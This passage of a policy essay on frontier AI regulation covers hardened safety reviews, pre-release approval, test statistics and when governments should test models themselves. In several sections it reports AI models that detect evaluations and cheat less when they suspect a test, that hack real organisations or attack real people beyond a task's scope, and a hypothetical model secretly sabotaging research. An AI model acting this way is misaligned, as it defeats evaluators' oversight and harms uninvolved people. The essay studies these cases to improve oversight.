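A more workable question is whether a better assessment could change a decision. The examiner would have to name the decision, such as releasing the model, giving staff access to it or leaving out a safeguard, and explain how the assessment's weakness could have affected it. Missing software in the hacking test qualifies, because a score above 50 percent requires stronger safeguards. A missing signature on a training record usually wouldn't affect a decision. If a developer replies that it would have released the model with the same safeguards whatever the test showed, the examiner should record that answer, because it means the test played no part in the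 decision.

### Signs that a review has hardened

A supervisor can look in ordinary records for signs that the review is becoming paperwork, without judging the science. The signs in the table are not proof, since each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What to compare | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment has ever changed a decision | Release plans before and after each assessment | Staff fix problems before the formal assessment starts |
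| Text repeats from one report to the next | The passages on uncertainty and known gaps | The method really hasn't changed |
| The report is finished after the release | The dates of the final analysis and the decision | The internal report was ready and only publication was late |
| Thresholds change as models approach them | Dated versions of the framework and the test results at the time | Staff learned something new about the danger |
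| The people who run the system don't know the assessment | What engineers say about its main assumptions | Security rules keep it from them |

xAI showed two of these signs in 2025, with the missing model card for Grok 4 and the hacking thresholds it dropped after that model had exceeded them. A developer can also reinterpret a threshold without rewriting it. When OpenAI answered the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, it relied partly on a clarification it had published with that same release. The clarification may well have been what OpenAI always meant, but an examiner would want to see a note of that meaning from before the model existed.

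The dispute over OpenAI's two frameworks may be a mild case of Power's decoupling. OpenAI wrote the newer framework to meet new laws. When critics could not find the risk tiers it promised, the company pointed to its older framework. If staff work from one document and the company shows regulators the other, examiners should base their questions on the document staff use.

On the first sign, OpenAI's record is better. Its training pauses in 2026 and its halt to internal use of one model all required it to give something up. Most of these decisions followed incidents, though, and an examiner would also want to find one that followed an assessment.

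Repeated text is the sign most likely to stop being useful. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York whose list of "traps" the MOD reproduces, warned organisations to be concerned when every safety case in a field starts to look the same. A language model can now rewrite last quarter's report until no sentence matches, so an examiner should compare the content instead of the wording. If two models differ greatly in ability but their reports list the same five limitations in different words, somebody has probably reused the analysis.

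### Countermeasures and their costs

Unannounced samples are the most direct remedy. The examiner picks a few claims from an assessment and asks to see the evidence that day, before anyone can tidy it. At the Nimrod handover in 2004, an auditor could have checked five random hazards in an afternoon, with about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of finding at least one that BAE had left open. The chance was that high because about 40 percent of the hazards were open. To catch rarer faults, the examiner should always add the claims on which the conclusion depends, as with repeated evaluations. But sampling interrupts engineers, possibly in the week before a release, and requires the developer to keep raw logs that would be valuable to a thief.

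Interviews with people who objected can reveal what a file leaves out. In a speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave warned of the false comfort of consensus and said he believed in having a "Mr Awkward" at the back of the room. He recommended simple questions, such as "What if?" and "Can you show me?" An examiner can find the awkward colleague by asking several people which of their colleagues disagreed most with the last assessment. But dissenters are sometimes wrong, and some have a grievance. In a team of eight, the managers will guess who talked, even if the examiner promises confidentiality. Interviews can also become a formality once the company's lawyers start to prepare people for them.

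A page limit forces the writer to decide what matters. Haddon-Cave wanted risk cases to be succinct and light on documents, and Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the rail crash, thought a safety case could refer to the detail instead of including it. But the writer may cut the doubts first. Anthropic's public risk report, for example, was less clear than the private one about how close the company was to a warning threshold. A safer rule would limit the argument to perhaps ten pages, put no limit on the supporting evidence, and require the first page to list everything unresolved. If BAE had filled in such a list honestly, the people at the Nimrod meeting would have seen the open hazards without reading its reports.

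Rotating examiners brings in people who haven't yet learned to accept the usual explanation, but it also loses knowledge of AI developers' systems, which take months to understand. Constant reorganisation helped distract the Ministry of Defence from safety in the years before the Nimrod was lost. A regulator could replace a third of each team every year, so that someone always remembers the last argument. Alternatively, it could have one newcomer write down every explanation that seems odd before the others say why it is normal.

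Expiry dates would keep unnecessary requirements from piling up. Each requirement would lapse after, say, 18 months unless an official gave a reason to keep it, which reverses the usual bias towards keeping everything. The risk is that officials may drop a check that guards against something rare. A check with a 5 percent chance of catching a serious problem each time staff carry it out will find nothing in ten successive reviews about 60 percent of the time, and will then look unnecessary. Before letting such a check lapse, the regulator should have someone plant a fault of the kind it is meant to catch. If the check misses the fault, the regulator can replace the check with a better one. If it finds the fault, the regulator should not drop it just because ten reviews found nothing.

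## Deciding which AI models still need their own test

Even when an examiner does more than check paperwork, the regulator relies mostly on tests the developer ran. For some models that is not enough, and the regulator should run its own tests or choose someone independent to run them. Some people want this for every frontier model, and several of their reasons apply even to a developer with an excellent process.

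### Why a good process may not be enough

Process review improves assessments over time, because an examiner finds weak methods and the developer fixes them before the next assessment. This works if the harm from the first mistake is tolerable, as when a bank underestimates its losses and then raises more capital. But nobody can recall a pathogen after it spreads, or a model's weights after a developer publishes them, so the next assessment may come too late. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates reversible from irreversible threats when it analyses the company's internal use of its models, and a regulator could do the same.

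A handful of developers may also share a mistaken method or a supplier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests, all built by one outside company, in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems without authorisation. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. If several developers bought tests with a fault like this from the same supplier, their assessments could all be wrong in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

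The same episode shows how a careful process can miss things. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, and it found three incidents. In August, while collecting files for METR, staff discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. An examiner who reviewed the first search would probably have thought it thorough.

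A new model can also have abilities that nobody expected, so an assessment method that worked on the last five models may fail on the sixth. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives unexpected abilities as one of its main reasons for government intervention and lists licensing among the options.

Finally, a developer may hide what it knows, as BAE did when it handed over the Nimrod safety case without disclosing how many hazards were still open. A regulator that runs the model on its own computers is harder to mislead than one that only reads the developer's files, provided the developer has handed over the version it intends to release.

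### Approval before release

Under approval regulation, a company can't sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence that it is safe. *Certified Safe* (2024) works out how this could apply to frontier AI, borrowing mainly from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft. The process would cover any model whose planned training exceeds a large amount of computing power:

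1. Before training, the developer applies for permission. It describes the model, the timetable and the abilities it expects, and the regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
3. After training, the developer and the regulator carry out and verify the experiments and compare the results with the list.
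4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a "deployment card", which sets the conditions for release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a looser version called release gate regulation. A regulator that was not satisfied by independent tests could ask for more tests, more safeguards or further training instead of simply refusing release. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act is the current bill in Congress closest to this approach.

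The best-known argument for approval comes from the history of medicines. In 1937 an American company sold a common drug in a liquid form that contained a poison used in antifreeze. Its laboratory had tested the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The case supports approval, but a regulator that used the company's own tests would have approved the medicine.

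Aviation is a more mixed precedent than *Certified Safe* suggests. The paper cites only two fatalities in US commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. But the FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of them crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and did not fully understand the flight-control software involved. An approval regulator that depends on the applicant's engineers therefore still has to judge how well they assess risk. *Certified Safe* proposes that the developer design the experiments, so its approval system would need process review as well.

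Critics object that approval is slow. Under a 1962 law, the US drug regulator has 180 days to turn down an application. OpenAI released models in June, July and September of 2026, so a regulator with that deadline could have been reviewing all three at once. A faster regulator would need shorter tests or more staff with scarce skills.

Approval can also be too static, because someone has to write the requirements before knowing exactly what the model can do. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this problem, and its five main challenges include specifying a complete list of requirements and creating a reliable experiment for each. Process review is meant for cases where a model's capabilities aren't fully known in advance.

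### What a clean result can rule out

The remaining objection is that approval is only as good as the test, and part of the problem is arithmetic. The 3/n rule, which gave the upper bound for safeguards that survived every attack, applies to whole models too. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of tasks, the chance of no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, and the bound is the p that makes this chance 5 percent:

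(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper 95 percent bound on the failure rate is about 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. The trials can't rule out a lower rate.

| True failure rate | Chance of 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% |

A model that fails once in 10,000 tasks would pass this test about three times out of four. If people then gave it a million tasks a day, it would fail about 100 of them. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, the regulator would need about three million trials without a failure.

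The formula also assumes the trials are independent. Running 30 scenarios 100 times each produces 3,000 results, but if the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the regulator learns little more than it would from 30 trials, and the bound is nearer 10 percent than 0.1 percent. More importantly, the bound applies only to situations like those in the test.

### Models that suspect a test

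A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, reports that the institute's pre-release tests show a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. In 96 percent of runs of one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

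A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and one that does believe it may still behave as usual. But there is some evidence that behaviour can change. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence reduced the previous version's cheating only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one kind of task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

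Anthropic has measured evaluation awareness more systematically. It examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during automated audits and judged that in 43 percent of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, a regulator can't correct a test score for the effect of awareness.

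Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly during it. This misled regulators for years because they tested the cars in a predictable way. Researchers exposed the deception by measuring emissions on the road. Training could also lead an AI model to behave differently when tested, without any engineer intending it.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly raise the 3/n bound. Suppose a model behaves well in 3,000 trials but considers that it might be in a test in 96 percent of them, as Mythos 5.2 did. In the worst case, it behaved well in those 96 percent only because of the suspicion. That leaves 120 informative trials, and the bound rises from 0.1 percent to about 2.5 percent (3/120). Even the 120 may be doubtful, because a model can suspect a test without writing the suspicion down. In another of AISI's tests, OpenAI's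 GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes.

Regulators can trust a bad result on a behaviour test more than a good one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which an earlier Claude model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think the situation is simulated. A regulator should therefore be more willing to restrict a model that fails such a test than to clear one that passes.

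### What AISI learned from its cyber range

Tests of ability suffer less from this problem, at least when the model is trying. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI did not plant a route into it. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models started without login details for the network and had to gain administrative control of its research systems. AISI gave them no guidance beyond this goal.

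OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Twelve runs were enough here because AISI was trying to show that an ability exists. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range were below 78 percent, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5 percent of the time. At $168 a run, the 12 runs probably cost around $2,000 in total, while the three million trials without a failure needed to rule out a one-in-a-million failure rate would cost about $500 million. A direct government test can cheaply show that a model is dangerous in a particular way, but the same budget won't be enough to show that a model is safe.

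The government's test also gives an independent check on OpenAI's own assessment, and in this case the two were consistent. OpenAI had already rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical" in September. Part of its definition of that rating is that a model can carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a general goal. AISI's range comes close to that description.

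Zorz lists several limits. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The range had automatic protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder, and it was smaller and tidier than most company networks. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The range also had a misconfigured router, which gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They could reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI disclosed the error, but nobody can tell from these runs how often the models would have succeeded without the advantage. A regulator that wanted to block a release because of such a result should first fix the router and repeat the test, since the developer would ask for that.

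This error made the models look more capable. An error that made them look less capable, such as a broken tool that caused every attack to fail, would be more dangerous because people seldom investigate reassuring results as closely. Government testers, like developers, therefore need someone outside the team to check their settings and logs.

A government test can also cause harm. When AISI tested Mythos 5, it deliberately gave the model internet access, as real attackers would have. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the task in 9 of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations. Ten runs would have had about a 90 percent chance of revealing a failure that common. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and tightened its controls. *Building a more secure environment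 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI could resume most of its evaluations only around the start of October. If the law had required an AISI test before every release, the government would have had to hold up releases during the pause or waive the requirement. A regulator with this duty would need at least one other qualified tester.

Even a good cyber range soon becomes too easy. In April, a model finished one of AISI's easier ranges for the first time, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Eight months later, the best models differed on the hardest range only in time and cost. AISI had expected that range to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

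A different test can put the limit somewhere else. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63 percent of the company's easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for AI. A law that banned any model able to solve an elite challenge would have allowed GPT-6 Astra, while one based on Zero Energy would have banned it.

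### Letting the process rating set the amount of testing

A regulator can combine the two approaches by testing less where the developer's process is better. For instance, it could test every model from a developer rated "weak", half of those from one rated "satisfactory" and a quarter from one rated "strong". As with repeated evaluations, it would choose which models to test at random, after the developer had submitted its own assessment. Developers with better ratings would release models sooner, and the regulator would collect independent results to compare with its ratings.

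A developer rated "strong" that released four models a year would have only about a one in three chance (0.75⁴) of going a year without a test. Ratings can be out of date. Silicon Valley Bank had a "strong" rating for liquidity less than two years before it failed in a run.

Sampling also saves less in AI than it would in banking, where one firm may have hundreds of models. Five frontier developers releasing four models a year each would produce only 20. A well-funded regulator could give all of them a basic test, and use the rating to decide how long the test lasts, how many threats it covers and how much of the developer's evidence the regulator reuses. This seems better than skipping some models, at least while there are so few.

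### Triggers that override the rating

Some events should lead to an outside test however good the developer's process is:

- The developer plans to publish the model's weights.
- Its own tests put the model close to a danger threshold, or the result depends on a new method that gives a lower score.
- The model used far more computing power in training than any earlier one, or did much better than the developer had forecast.
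- Staff want to give a model access to the internet or to important internal systems for the first time.
- An incident has shown that an assumption in the last assessment was false.

Voluntary testing has no such triggers. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but under a voluntary arrangement the developer decides whether its reason is good enough.

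Developers can game fixed triggers too. If the trigger is an amount of computing power, a company may train a model with just under that amount and improve it afterwards by other means. Examiners would therefore need the authority to order a test when no trigger applies. Evaluators based inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could begin the test sooner because they would already have access to the model.

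### A floor under the developer's own estimate

Bank regulators have another way to limit how much they rely on a firm's judgement. After studies found that banks' own models produced very different results for the same loans, the Basel Committee agreed in 2017 on an "output floor". A bank can still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 percent of the total calculated with the regulators' standard method.

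Suppose the standard method gives a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and the bank's own models give €60 billion. At the minimum capital ratio of 8 percent, the bank's own figure would require €4.8 billion of capital. With the full floor, the bank has to count €72.5 billion and hold €5.8 billion, and the supervisor doesn't have to prove that the bank's estimate is wrong. The standard method would require €8 billion, so the bank still benefits from its models, but they can lower its requirement by no more than 27.5 percent.

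The floor is not yet fully in force everywhere. The European Union is phasing it in, from 50 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2026 and the full 72.5 percent in 2030, though some concessions last longer. At the 2026 level, the bank in the example could still use its own figure of €60 billion. The floor would first raise its requirement in 2028, when it reaches 65 percent. The United Kingdom plans to start phasing it in in January 2027. In the United States, a 2010 law set a different floor, which keeps large banks' minimum requirements from falling below those that apply to banks generally.

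AI has no standard formula for total risk, so a floor of 72.5 percent of it would have no meaning. A regulator could instead set a default list of safeguards for every model above a certain size and decide which of them a developer's own assessment can remove. In the invented hacking case, the first score of 38 percent would have let the developer release the model without stronger safeguards. With a floor, the developer might have dropped the strictest filters but kept account monitoring and strong protection of the weights, so the poor test would have done less damage while it went unnoticed.

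Once a bank reaches its capital floor, a better risk model no longer lowers its capital requirement, and a safer loan may not either. Similarly, a developer that must keep certain safeguards regardless of its test results has less reason to pay for good tests. A floor for AI developers should therefore cover only the safeguards that matter most if the assessment is wrong.

### A decision table

A regulator can consider four things when deciding whether a model needs its own test. The first is how severe the worst plausible harm is. The second is whether the developer could reverse its planned step and stop the harm if the assessment turned out to be wrong. The third is whether a test exists that would probably reveal the danger, even if the model detected signs that it was being tested. The fourth is how far the regulator can trust the developer's process, preferably based on past results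 and not just documents.

| Severity | Reversible? | Measurable? | Trust in the process | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Yes | Yes or no | High | Reviews the process and tests a few models at random |
| Limited | Yes | Yes | Low | Tests every model until the process improves |
| Limited | Yes | No | Low | Keeps the default safeguards and requires corrections |
| Limited | No | Yes or no | High or low | Treats the step as severe if the harm could spread or add up, and otherwise follows the rows above |
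| Severe | Yes | Yes | High | Gives every model a basic test and runs a full one when a trigger applies |
| Severe | Yes | Yes | Low | Runs a full test before each wider release |
| Severe | Yes | No | High | Allows a gradual release with monitoring and a rehearsed way to stop it |
| Severe | Yes | No | Low | Keeps the model in restricted use until the process improves |
| Severe | No | Yes | High or low | Runs a full test first, and has a second team repeat a reassuring result |
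| Severe | No | No | High or low | Does not allow the step yet, though it may allow a smaller, reversible one |

A model with Astra's hacking ability falls under "severe" and "measurable". As long as customers can use it only through OpenAI's own service, OpenAI can withdraw it, but can't undo attacks that have already happened. If OpenAI wanted to publish the weights, the model would move to the second-last row. A model that might secretly sabotage its developer's research is harder to place, because it may pass a test only because it recognises that it is being tested. If the developer wanted to give such a model control of systems, and staff could not take that control back, the last row would apply. The regulator would then have to refuse without a failed test to justify it, so the law would need to put the burden of proof on the developer.
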